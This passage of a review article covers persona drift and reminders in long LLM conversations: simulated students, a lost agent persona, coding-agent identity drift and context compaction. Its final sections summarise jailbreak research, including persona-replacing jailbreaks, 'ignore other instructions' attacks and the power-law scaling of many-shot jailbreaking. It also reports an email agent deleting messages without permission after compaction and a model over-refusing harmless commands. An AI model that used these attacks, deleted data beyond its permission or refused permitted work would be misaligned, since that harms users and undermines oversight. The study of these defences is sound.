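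These results don't show how long a reminder would work if it stayed in the conversation, because the software inserted each reminder for a single reply and then deleted it. The student spoke twice between checkpoints, so even the score right after a reminder combined one reply written with the reminder and one written without it. Once the reminder was deleted, its effect could last only through the first of those replies, which stayed in the transcript as an example of the persona, and that one good example evidently did not outweigh all the others. A reminder that stayed in the transcript might work for longer, or it might lose influence as newer text accumulated after it.

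### Can drift level off while a persona keeps fading?

Leins and colleagues adapted their reminders from Dongre and colleagues, who had reached the more hopeful conclusion that drift settles at an equilibrium and that reminders lower it. Behind the straight line they fitted is a more general model of how the divergence D from GPT-4.1's predictions changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

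The function g describes how the divergence tends to rise or fall from its current level. η is random variation within fixed limits, and δ is the correction from a reminder, which is zero at turns without one.

If g is a straight line, a + b × D with b negative, and a reminder of strength δ arrives at every turn, the equilibrium D* is:

D* = (a − δ) ÷ (−b)

With a at 10 and b at −0.5, the divergence settles around 20 without reminders and around 16 with a reminder of strength 2 at every turn. But Dongre and colleagues gave only two reminders per conversation. In their model, isolated reminders lower the divergence temporarily but don't change the level where it settles.

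The paper also offers a bound on how far the divergence can be from its equilibrium:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) ÷ (1 − λ)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the initial distance shrinks, ε is the largest possible random change, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Dongre and colleagues interpret the bound as showing that reminders can lower the equilibrium when δ̄ is greater than ε. But the last term is then negative, so as the conversation goes on and the first term vanishes, the right-hand side drops below zero, which is impossible for an upper limit on a distance. The result can therefore serve only as an illustration, which is how the paper describes it.

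Dongre and colleagues also set up a task in which a model had to restate a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, while each new message pushed it towards a chattier style or a personal anecdote. In the paper's worked example, which has a limit of 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B's reported word counts are 118, then 170 and 160, then 125 after a reminder of the rules. The example illustrates restoration but is weak evidence for it, because the printed answers are far shorter than those counts, and two of the three bullet points in the answer after the reminder are about the format and the reminder itself instead of photosynthesis, the subject of the passage.

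In the customer simulations, OpenAI's o1 also rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal. Reminders raised the average rating by 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the model, so they improved the role-play even though the evidence for a lower equilibrium there is weak.

One study found that the decline levelled off and the other found that it continued. Both findings can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. Leins and colleagues compared each student with its own behaviour at the start, while Dongre and colleagues compared two models that had read the same conversation. If the conversation pulled both models away from the goal in a similar way, the gap between them would stay level while both got worse. GPT-4.1 had the customer's original goal to guide it, which should limit this effect, but the measure cannot rule it out.

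The conversations also differed in how well an ordinary reply can act as a reminder. A shop assistant who asks which item the customer wants to exchange reminds the customer of their goal. A friend who asks about group work does much less to remind the student that they have ADHD.

Without reminders, the students' scores fell steeply at first and more slowly later, and curves that allowed for this slowdown fitted them much better than a straight line. The scores may still have been approaching an equilibrium that 28 turns were too few to reach. Even a stable score can be a bad one, since a portrayal that settled at 7 points out of 54 would have lost most of its original symptoms.

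### Repeating an instruction after the model has broken it

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a single lapse on later answers, which neither of the previous two studies did. It used instructions that a program can check, such as to begin every answer with "Indeed", to use bullet points or to avoid the letter y. The researchers tested two Gemma models from Google and two Llama 3 models from Meta, all several generations old, in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns. They gave the instruction in the first user message, with no system prompt.

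In the recovery test, the assistant's early answers all followed the instruction. Five turns before the final question, the researchers inserted an answer that broke it. The model then answered four ordinary questions itself. Whenever an answer broke the instruction, including the inserted one, the researchers applied a repair. Re-instruction repeated the instruction in the next user message. Rewriting replaced that answer in the transcript with a compliant one. Summarizing replaced the entire conversation with a summary, followed by the instruction and the next question.

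A fourth repair, instruction-guided attention, changed the model's internals. It calculates attention over the instruction and over the rest of the conversation separately, then mixes the two results:

a = α × a(instruction) + (1 − α) × a(context)

With α at 0.6, the instruction makes up 60% of the mixture no matter how long the conversation gets. The split-softmax method of Li and colleagues also increases the instruction's share, but that share still shrinks as attention to the instruction decays.

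Robinette and colleagues then counted how often the answer to the final question followed the instruction, averaged here over the three conversation lengths:

| Model | No repair | Re-instruct | Rewrite | Summarize | Guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 77.6% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 60.0% | – |
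| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 78.8% | – |

Re-instruction was the only repair in the table that helped all four models, though the gain was modest for three of them. A variant that also told the model what was wrong with its last answer helped all four by similar amounts. Summarizing worked well for Gemma 2 but slightly harmed the two Llama models. Summarizing removes the bad answer, but in this test it also removed up to 44 good ones that the model could have imitated. It might work better in a conversation that had gone wrong for longer.

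Guided attention gave the best result for one model and the worst for another. The paper's headline improvement of 79% is the relative increase from 46.4% to 83.1% for Gemma 2. With this method, the smaller Gemma often avoided answering the question, and such replies seldom followed the instruction. Raising α to 0.8 made that model repeat a single word over and over, evidently because too much attention to the instruction left too little for the conversation.

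The large gain for Gemma 2 probably reflects more than recovery from the planted lapse. In a separate test with no lapse, the model followed the instruction 69.6% of the time. Re-instruction raised compliance above that baseline, with a recovery fraction of about 1.3, perhaps because the final question now followed a fresh copy of the instruction. But if the lapse had caused the loss, rewriting the bad answers should have recovered most of it, and that raised compliance by only 6 points. Gemma 2 seems to have stopped following the instruction for some other reason, and repeating the instruction helped with that too.

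In another experiment, every previous answer in the history broke the instruction, which the researchers stated either once at the start or in every user message, including the last. After nine bad answers, Llama 3 70B complied 59% of the time when the instruction was stated once and 76% when every message repeated it. After 49 bad answers, the figures were 16% and 31%. For Gemma 2, repetition made almost no difference after 49 bad answers (42.5% against 43.2%).

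In this experiment, a model could still follow its own bad example even when the message it was answering contained the instruction. The design may understate the effect of a reminder, because every repetition except the last was followed by another violation, so the transcript contained dozens of examples of the instruction being ignored. A single reminder after a history of violations might work better than the fiftieth in a row, but the experiment did not test this.

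### When the description drops out of the system prompt

The agent Paul, which Fraile Navarro studied, had lost its description altogether, while the conversation that the description had shaped stayed in place.

In February 2026 Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, had been answering heartbeats, which are automatic messages that wake an agent at intervals to check whether anything needs doing. The user then sent an ordinary greeting through the chat service Discord. The agent thought Paul was somebody else and treated the greeting as part of a conversation between Paul and the user. It said that it had no direct access to Discord. The user replied that they were reading its messages on Discord, and the next answer sounded like Paul again.

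The agent lost its role because OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to Discord and sent the heartbeats, supplied the persona description only at the start of a session. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats displaced the persona, but the agent never lost its role in 46 tests that kept the description in the system prompt throughout, including a verbatim replay of the incident.

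This let Fraile Navarro run a controlled experiment, removing the description while leaving the history untouched. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human message arrived. A session counted as a failure if the agent answered with the stock acknowledgement meant for heartbeats, did not recognise that the user was talking to it, or spoke of Paul as another person. When the description was missing, all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, as did all ten with 15, so a gradual build-up is unlikely. With more heartbeats, bare acknowledgements became rarer and explicit denials of being Paul took their place.

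The conversation history was apparently also enough to sustain the persona without its description, at least briefly. When a human exchange about the persona replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 agents spoke of Paul as somebody else. But the exchange differed from the automatic, nearly empty heartbeats in being both human and rich in detail about Paul, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

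The agents that lost the persona fell back on the model's trained default and said they were Claude. An agent could lose the persona without any visible sign. In ten further sessions, the user's message did not mention the name Paul, and none of the agents spoke of Paul as another person, but all ten still said they were Claude when Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking. The 20 agents that appeared to have kept the persona may therefore have kept less of it than their replies suggested.

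Returning the persona description to the system prompt reversed the failure. The recovery fraction was 1 in the five conversations that showed both the loss and the return, though only for the first reply afterwards. The repair also worked in all ten sessions where the restored prompt left out a line saying that the agent was on Discord, so that line did not explain the success. A correction from the user was much less reliable. It restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions, and rarely restored the persona.

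### Why the system prompt may count for more

Restoring Paul's description brought the role back completely, whereas re-injecting the students' descriptions only slowed their decline. One possible reason is that the students' reminders had a lower rank, since they were user messages that only began with the word "System:". Any user can type that word, so a well-trained model should not treat it as a sign of authority.

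Another possible reason is that a system prompt accompanies every reply, whereas the students on the fixed schedule had a reminder in view for only 3 of their 14 replies. In Paul's case, the system prompt without the persona description also still contained the instructions for the software's default assistant, Claude. The conversation history presented the speaker as Paul, while the system prompt, the highest-ranking text in the request, supported a different identity. Restoring the description added support for Paul's identity to the system prompt.

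Fraile Navarro's experiment does not separate these explanations, because the description was either in the system prompt or absent. Testing the effect of rank would require putting the same description in a user message at the same point in the conversation. If that worked equally well, having the text in the request would matter more than its position. Ding and colleagues put an identity reminder in user messages during long coding sessions, but it restated the default assistant role, not a missing persona. The students' descriptions stayed in the system prompt throughout, but their portrayal still faded. The system prompt may be better at establishing which character is speaking than at maintaining that character's habits.

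A model may not follow an instruction even when it is supplied with every request. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores standing instructions apart from the transcript and includes them in each request. In its example, the user asks for every answer to begin with the letter r. Both this system and an ordinary one comply in the first turn and fail in the fourth. By the tenth, only the system that stores the instruction separately complies again. A single conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that a permanent instruction may help a model recover from a lapse even when the instruction doesn't prevent it.

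Using the system prompt also saves space. The text missing from Paul's prompt was about 17,000 characters long. In a system prompt, it takes up that space once per request. If the software instead re-injected it into the conversation a hundred times and kept every copy, the copies would add 1.7 million characters, more than many models can process. Li and colleagues noted this problem when they repeated much shorter system prompts. Leins and colleagues avoided it by deleting each reminder, but this also removed any lasting effect the reminder might have had.

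OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation page now describes a prompt that the program builds for every run of the agent. According to Fraile Navarro, later versions supply the persona with every turn by default but keep the old behaviour as an option. The short reminder from the student experiment could do harm in an installation that still uses that option. It is an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt, and after the first turn the only assistant described there is Claude.

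## Identity reminders in long coding sessions

Paul and the simulated students had personas written for them, but a programmer who works for hours with a coding agent, a model that reads and edits files and runs commands, usually just wants the model's default assistant. Ding and colleagues tested whether long coding sessions pull models away from that default, and whether one short reminder brings them back. The reminder raised nearly every model's score almost to the top of the study's scale. But it also raised scores well above their undisturbed level, including for one model that had not drifted, so a high score after the reminder doesn't by itself mean that the earlier behaviour returned.

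### Questioning a copy of the session

The study's 57 sessions came from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on their own projects and had agreed to publication. The researchers compared 23 models from ten organisations using one representative session, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked through 1,242 turns. An agent often takes many actions before it returns to the user, so these turns contained 9,643 messages, which the researchers call agent steps.

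Asking a personal question during a live session would change the session, so the researchers copied the transcript up to a chosen step, added a question to the copy, scored the answer and threw the copy away. For the representative session, they did this at 12 points, from step 100 to step 8,800. Except for Sonnet 4.5, the 23 models were reading a transcript that another model had produced. GPT-4.1, for example, received Claude's messages as if they were its own. The results for these models therefore show how they respond to another model's history, which may differ from the drift they would produce themselves.

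The main measure used five questions about the model as a programmer: what its favourite programming language was, whether it had ever debugged a really frustrating problem, what kind of code it found most beautiful, whether it got tired of helping with bugs, and what it would redesign about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer from 0 to 3. A model got 3 if it hedged fully, for instance by explaining that it had no personal preferences before comparing languages, and 0 if it simply chose Python and gave its reasons. The scale measures register, or how the model talks about itself, so a low score doesn't mean a worse answer.

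Any long text might change a model's manner, so the researchers also asked the questions after filler of the same length and turn structure, without the content of the work. The difference is the drift gap:

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

Over the 12 points, the gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.23 to 1.40 and GPT-4o from 2.95 to 2.57, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.00, but the researchers measured it at only one point. Neither a model's developer nor training for extended reasoning reliably predicted which models would drift.

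Two checks suggest that the method didn't create the gap. Factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. The researchers had also asked the models to set the coding task aside before each personal question, which might have invited a more personal answer. Without that request, Sonnet 4.5 still had a gap of 1.18 late in the session.

Newer models differ just as widely. In tests on ten sessions in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, larger than any in the original comparison. The gap was 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

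### Drift without a long decline

The assistant's manner can drift within the first 25 steps of a session, rather than gradually over hours of work. Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps, with 25 answers per point in each condition. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 after five steps. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no gap at five steps but reached 0.68 after 25. Opus 4.1 did not drift at any point.

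The gap didn't grow much once it appeared. Across all 57 sessions, the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.04 points smaller in the last third than in the first. The models usually read a window of about 30,000 characters however far the session had advanced, which could have kept the gap from growing. But when the researchers supplied untruncated histories, the gap still changed by only 0.01 points from one end to the other. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.17 to 0.18, doesn't rule out modest growth.

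The researchers also shuffled the session's messages or substituted text from an unrelated session, and the scores barely changed (by 0.018 and 0.013 points). So the drift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context and very little on what happened in that session. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends largely on the latest message. The models in Lu and colleagues' study did not drift while coding, but the conversations were much shorter and the study measured internal activity, not self-description.

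If drift depends on the kind of text the model is reading, a reminder only has to outweigh the influence of the current text, not reverse change accumulated over thousands of steps. This makes it less surprising that a few dozen words could have a large effect after 8,800 steps.

### Why a summary doesn't reset the model

Long sessions eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. The usual remedy is context compaction, which Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The agent software prompts the model to summarize its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. This might also remove the drift, since it discards the transcript that caused it.

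Ding and colleagues measured the drift gap in four Claude models before and after each of the first five compactions in the representative session. The gap rose about as often as it fell across these 20 comparisons, and no model returned to its undisturbed manner after all five compactions. In a larger analysis of 169 before-and-after pairs, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.019.

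The summary may still have reset the agent's behaviour briefly, until coding messages filled the context again, and the measurements could have missed it. In the representative session, the second measurement came 100 steps after each compaction, and the onset tests had shown that 25 steps or fewer were enough to cause drift in three of the four models. A reset that brief would make no practical difference to someone who continues working.

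### A reminder in two parts

The reminder consists of two short exchanges, about 78 tokens in total, which the researchers placed between the session and the question. The first user message begins "[Reminder] You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences". It also includes a rule to answer in one line of bash, the language of the command line, and introduces an example. The researchers wrote both of the assistant's replies. The first is "Understood." In the second exchange, the user asks for a list of the files in the current directory, and the assistant replies with only the command, ls.

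The example is there because drift also affected the format of answers. After the real session, the Claude models often added explanations and formatting when the researchers asked for a single line of bash with no explanation. At one late point, Sonnet 4.6's answers were 13.8 times as long as its answers after filler. Models from other organisations that did not share Claude's manner did not have this problem. Sonnet 4.6 also avoided it when the request specified the exact output, such as a one-word answer or a particular JSON object (a structured text format that programs read).

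Each part of the reminder repaired a different behaviour when tested separately. The identity sentence alone raised scores on the personal questions to about 3, but the models followed the one-line format only about 30% of the time, and their answers were over 20 times as long as after filler. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models took the reminder as permission to explain more. The example alone raised format compliance to about 95% but left scores on the personal questions at their drifted level. With both parts, those scores were about 3 and compliance was at least 93%.

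Longer reminders did not help much. The identity sentence, about 30 tokens long, was enough for a perfect score on the personal questions in the three Claude models that had drifted. A version of about 200 tokens, with more examples, gave similar results to the standard reminder. Each part of the reminder mainly corrected what it stated or demonstrated. This is an early sign that the reminder works more by giving the model a specific instruction than by returning it to an earlier state.

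### How much an unrelated exchange can do

Ding and colleagues wrote placebo reminders in the same four-message format to separate the effect of the reminder's content from the effect of any interruption. In one, the user asks for unit conversions as bare numbers, and the example converts two kilometres to "2000". Another asks for terse headings for notes, and a third, from an earlier round of tests, asks for short numbered lists. They also tested the real reminder's instruction without its example, stating it once before the session and again just before the question.

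These tests used Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions, with 300 answers per condition. The scores combine questions asked immediately after the inserted text and questions asked much later:

| Inserted text | Mean score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Note headings (placebo) | 1.90 |
| Unit conversions (placebo) | 2.00 |
| Numbered lists (placebo) | 2.16 |
| Identity reminder with example | 2.91 |
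| Same instruction stated twice, no example | 2.99 |

The reminder raised the score by 1.37 points, while placebos that didn't mention the assistant's identity raised it by 0.36 to 0.62. The reminder's gain was 0.91 points larger than that of the unit-conversion placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.02. The reminder's content clearly matters, but without a placebo comparison it would have appeared to explain the whole gain.

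The placebos may not have been entirely neutral. Each contained a request for brief, impersonal answers and an example of one, which could have made the model less likely to talk about its tastes. By contrast, the placebo in *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, was a notice about the simulation's research purpose, with no behavioural instruction.

The agents did no better with this notice repeated at every step than with their instructions given only at the start. The estimated probability that an agent showed its intended persona was 62.7% with the notice, 66.5% without it and 87.3% when the real instructions were repeated. So inserting text does not always have an effect independent of its content, and a placebo's form may matter as much as its presence.

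Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5 had an average gap of about 0.17. If that average holds for these ten sessions, the model's undisturbed level, meaning its score after filler, would be about 1.7. In that case, even the placebos raised the model above its undisturbed level, so recovering lost behaviour cannot account for all of their effect, let alone the reminder's.

The reminder was no better than the placebo at getting the model to follow output formats. Ding and colleagues fixed the design in advance. In 20 sessions, they asked Sonnet 5 for output in four formats, including tables and JSON, that the reminder had not demonstrated. A program checked the output, which passed 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the placebo, a set of unit conversions. Most failures without an insertion were correct answers wrapped in unwanted formatting marks.

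Emphasizing the required format in the request may be a simpler remedy for format errors. When the researchers did this three times per request in a preliminary version of the test, all 900 answers passed, with or without an inserted exchange beforehand.

### Distance and placement

The identity reminder lasted far longer than the reminders to the simulated students, which lost much of their effect by the next checkpoint. Ding and colleagues first separated the reminder from the questions with up to 20 short exchanges, such as a request to run the tests and the answer "done". Sonnet 4.5 gave five answers at each distance, and all of them scored 3.

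This test was easy because the exchanges were neutral and came at a single point in one session. The researchers then let real sessions continue after the reminder and questioned Sonnet 5 up to about 100 assistant messages later. Its score stayed near the maximum. Repeating the reminder every 30 messages made little difference, though the score had almost no room to improve.

For comparison, they also inserted the user's original goal word for word, with a request to keep working towards it. The effect faded with distance, and the score approached that of sessions with no insertion. But the goal concerned the programming task, not how the model should talk about itself. The result therefore doesn't show how well restating a goal keeps a model working towards it, which is what Dongre and colleagues had measured.

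Two differences from the student experiment probably explain much of why the identity reminder kept working. Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after one reply, whereas the identity reminder stayed in the transcript. The questions were also directly about matters the reminder had settled, so the model only had to find and apply a sentence it could still read. The students had to express their symptoms unprompted, in a conversation about something else.

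The format test required this kind of unprompted behaviour, and the reminder's benefit did fade there. The model passed 95.0% of the time immediately after the reminder, compared with 82.1% without one. About 100 messages later, its pass rate had fallen to 85.4%, while the rate without a reminder was still 82.1%. The same reminder can therefore affect one behaviour for longer than another.

Placement mattered less than content. When the researchers put the identity text in the system prompt instead of a recent user message, all four Claude models scored lower, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.83 with no reminder, 2.57 with the text in the system prompt and 3.00 with it in a recent user message, so the system-prompt version still achieved about 80% of the gain.

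In this comparison, the text's rank and its distance from the question changed together. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) provides some evidence about rank alone. Its agent, OpenDev, inserts short reminders just before decisions where the model tends to go wrong, such as ending a task too early. In early experiments, the developers found noticeably higher compliance when these reminders had the user's role than when they had the system's, though they give no figures. This is the reverse of OpenAI's published ranking. A recent message from the user may work better for correcting the next action.

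### Restoration or a new instruction?

For Sonnet 4.5, the recovery fraction is:

(3.00 − 0.83) ÷ (1.47 − 0.83) = 2.17 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 3.4

The reminder raised the score by more than three times the amount the session had lowered it. Sonnet 4.5 expressed preferences fairly often after filler, but hedged every time with the reminder. Faithfully restoring its behaviour would have returned the score to about 1.47, which looks mediocre on this scale.

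The other Claude models show the same pattern, with each score averaged over the 12 points in the representative session:

| Model | After filler | After the session | With the reminder | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | Not meaningful |

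Opus 4.1 talked freely about its preferences after both filler and the coding session, so there was no drift to reverse. The reminder still raised its score by 1.84 points. All four models ended near the maximum regardless of where they started, as one would expect if they were following a new instruction.

The reminder's wording supports this reading. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the questions ask for its favourite language and the code it finds most beautiful. A model that had never read a coding session could use the same statement to answer them. Ding and colleagues describe the reminder as a general aid to compliance, not a specific remedy for drift.

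However, some of the questions were about frustration and tiredness, not aesthetic preferences, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 on those too. It apparently generalised from being told that it was an AI assistant. The placebos also raised scores without mentioning preferences, so a short, businesslike exchange can bring back some of the assistant's manner. A better test of restoration, which the study did not include, would name the role without describing the answer and count a return to each model's own undisturbed score as success.

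It is also unclear how much of the role the models had lost. On questions such as "Who are you?", the average gap across six models that drifted was 0.09, against 0.61 on the programming questions and 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user. Unlike the agent that had stopped speaking as Paul, these models still identified themselves as the right character, but they more readily attributed tastes and experiences to it.

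The five judges' disagreement over the 57 sessions also makes the size of the gap less certain, because the largest estimate came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplied the main scores. The comparison of 23 models is more reliable. When GPT-5 rescored 190 answers, it produced the same average gap as Sonnet, 0.32. The two judges' scores were within one point 94% of the time but identical only 61% of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

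The internal measurements also don't show that the reminder restored an earlier state. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen3 32B's activations back along the Assistant Axis, and the score for register fell by 0.24 points. They did this at one layer, whereas activation capping uses several. They didn't measure whether the reminder moves activations along this axis, so we can't tell from this experiment how the reminder works.

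### Manners and conduct

The drift in these sessions affected how models spoke about themselves, how long their answers were and whether they kept to a format. A stated preference for Python harms nobody, but extra text around a command can do real, though limited, harm by breaking software that expects the command alone. Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank models by safety.

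The quality of the coding did not clearly decline. At 25 points in the representative session, the researchers asked three models for the agent's next action and compared their answers with what the agent had done. Their answers matched more closely after they read the real session than after an equally long session about another task. This advantage shrank when missing or unusable answers counted as failures, and was then statistically significant for only one model. It probably came from knowing the task rather than from drift, but it is a reason to prefer a reminder to a fresh conversation, which would discard that knowledge.

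Reminders can also address the quality of the work. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, twice on 200 programming tasks. In the second run, a program examined each result from the coding environment and decided whether to insert a reminder before the next action, for example to keep the model from changing code without evidence that it needed changing. The model made fewer errors in this run, across all four types the researchers counted. The reminders drew attention to information the model already had but was not using. The study had no placebo, so some of the benefit may have come from the interruption itself.

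Compaction made little difference to register, but it can seriously affect conduct. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover many of the requirements from its files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

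In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user gave permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. When the user's first message after compaction restated the restriction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions, a recovery fraction of about 0.57.

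## Safety reminders against jailbreak prompts and many-shot pressure

Unlike anyone in the coding sessions, the writer of a jailbreak prompt is trying to change how the model behaves, and can keep rewording the prompt until it gets past any reminder the developer has added. Reminders have still cut attack success rates sharply, in some tests from more than half of attempts to a few percent. But almost all of these tests deliver the reminder together with the attack, so they measure how well it prevents a model from complying. There is much less evidence on whether a reminder can restore the behaviour of a model that has already complied.

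### A reminder on either side of the message

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed the user's message between two short texts. The first told ChatGPT to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content and to answer the query "in a responsible way". The second began with "Remember" and repeated most of this. The researchers named the method after a psychological technique in which people give themselves cues to do what they intended.

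They tested it on 580 prompts, which combined 58 jailbreak texts from a public collection with 10 harmful requests. All but one of the jailbreak texts gave the model a persona that didn't have to follow the usual rules, so these attacks worked largely by replacing the assigned role. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Model | No reminder | With reminder | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
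| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

The success rate in the first row is higher than a typical jailbreak would have achieved against GPT-3.5, because the researchers discarded jailbreaks that worked on that model 20% of the time or less. In a further test on GPT-3.5, the opening and closing reminders worked better together than either did alone, and the opening reminder alone worked better than the closing one.

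Xie and colleagues also tried two attacks on the defence itself, both telling the model to ignore any instructions outside the user's message. The reminder still worked against both, but the success rate depended on how the researchers worded the attack. Two handwritten attacks are a weak test, since a real attacker could try hundreds of variants.

The reminder barely changed GPT-3.5's scores on most of the twelve standard language tasks used to check for side effects. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the reminder seemed to make the model choose "neutral" more often. None of the tasks contained harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could not show whether the reminder makes the model refuse legitimate requests.

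### Recalled values or a plain instruction

Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on values in training, benefited least from the reminder. Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder can only remind a model of values it already has. In the coding sessions, however, the identity reminder worked much like a new instruction. If safety reminders work the same way, they should help any model that follows instructions well, whatever its values.

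The success rates above support the researchers' interpretation less than they seem to. On the log-odds scale that Bigelow and colleagues used, the reminder shifted Vicuna by about 1.0 and Llama 2, which had far more safety training, by about 1.1. The reminder prevented a much smaller share of attacks on Vicuna mainly because those attacks were much more likely to succeed before it was added. This calculation is rough, since each rate is an average over prompts of very different strength, but it suggests that the reminder affected the two models about equally, which leaves little for differences in their values to explain.

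A newer experiment offers better support. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave them 270 harmful commands, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm. The commands were plain requests without jailbreaks. They then applied the 2023 reminder, with "ChatGPT" changed to "AI", to the 17 models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of cases. The average violation rate of these models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

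One of the 17 was a later version of GPT-3.5. Its violation rate was 93.3% without the reminder, and since no model improved by more than 13 points, its rate with the reminder was still at least 80%. The same words that had protected GPT-3.5 against most jailbreaks did little here, probably because the model had learned to refuse requests for harmful text but not harmful commands to a robot, so the reminder had no refusal to restore. The wording may also have contributed, because it warns against harmful "content", which may not seem to include a command to move a robot.

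The reminder also made one model much less useful. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, refused 7.0% of harmless commands without the reminder and 96.3% with it. It still violated medical ethics on more than 70% of harmful commands.

### Uneven protection

Researchers now mostly use the self-reminder as a baseline for newer defences. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested it on diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. On one such model, LLaDA-8B, the reminder lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 63.3% to 28.4%.

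That average covers very different results. Against an attack that only rewords the request, the reminder cut the success rate from 50.3% to 4.6%. It barely helped against an attack designed for diffusion models, which mixes text with blanks for the model to fill. That attack's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 94.9%. A developer who tested only the first attack would greatly overestimate the protection.

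Hazimeh and colleagues measured over-refusal using XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. LLaDA-8B refused 12.2% of them without the reminder and 20.6% with it, while another diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed no increase. The researchers' own defence checks the model's internal state before the model writes anything and blocks the request if that state looks harmful. On LLaDA-8B, it reduced the average attack success rate to 3.3% and refused 15.6% of the XSTest questions, doing better than the reminder on both measures. However, it requires access to the model's internals, while adding a reminder only requires editing the prompt.

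### How many-shot pressure grows

Most of the attacks so far rely on what the user tells the model to do or be, but many-shot pressure relies on repetition. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that on several tasks, five invented exchanges with a compliant assistant had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The exchanges didn't have to be about the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied enough.

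The researchers measured the attack's strength by the probability P that the model assigns to a given harmful answer after n examples. Averaged over many questions, its negative logarithm followed a power law:

average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly further examples have an effect, and K is a floor that the value cannot fall below, however many examples are added. A smaller value means a harmful answer is more likely, so defenders want C and K to be large and α to be close to zero.

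Suppose "yes" is the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question, with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, −log P is 4, so the probability of "yes" is e^(−4), or about 2%. With 16 examples, −log P is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which gives 37%. With 64 it is 0.5 (61%), and with 256 it is 0.25 (78%). Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves −log P, so the attack keeps getting stronger, but each new example adds less than the one before.

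Suppose safety training doubles C to 8 and leaves α unchanged. A single example then gives a probability of only 0.03%, so the model seems far safer in an ordinary test. But the attacker can still reach 37% by using 64 examples instead of 16. If training had instead reduced α to 0.1 and left C at 4, even 256 examples would give only about 10%.

Anil and colleagues found that training acted like the first kind of change. Ordinary safety training raised C and left α roughly the same, as did training aimed at the attack, in which the model saw up to ten bad examples followed by a harmless answer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of this research, therefore says that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

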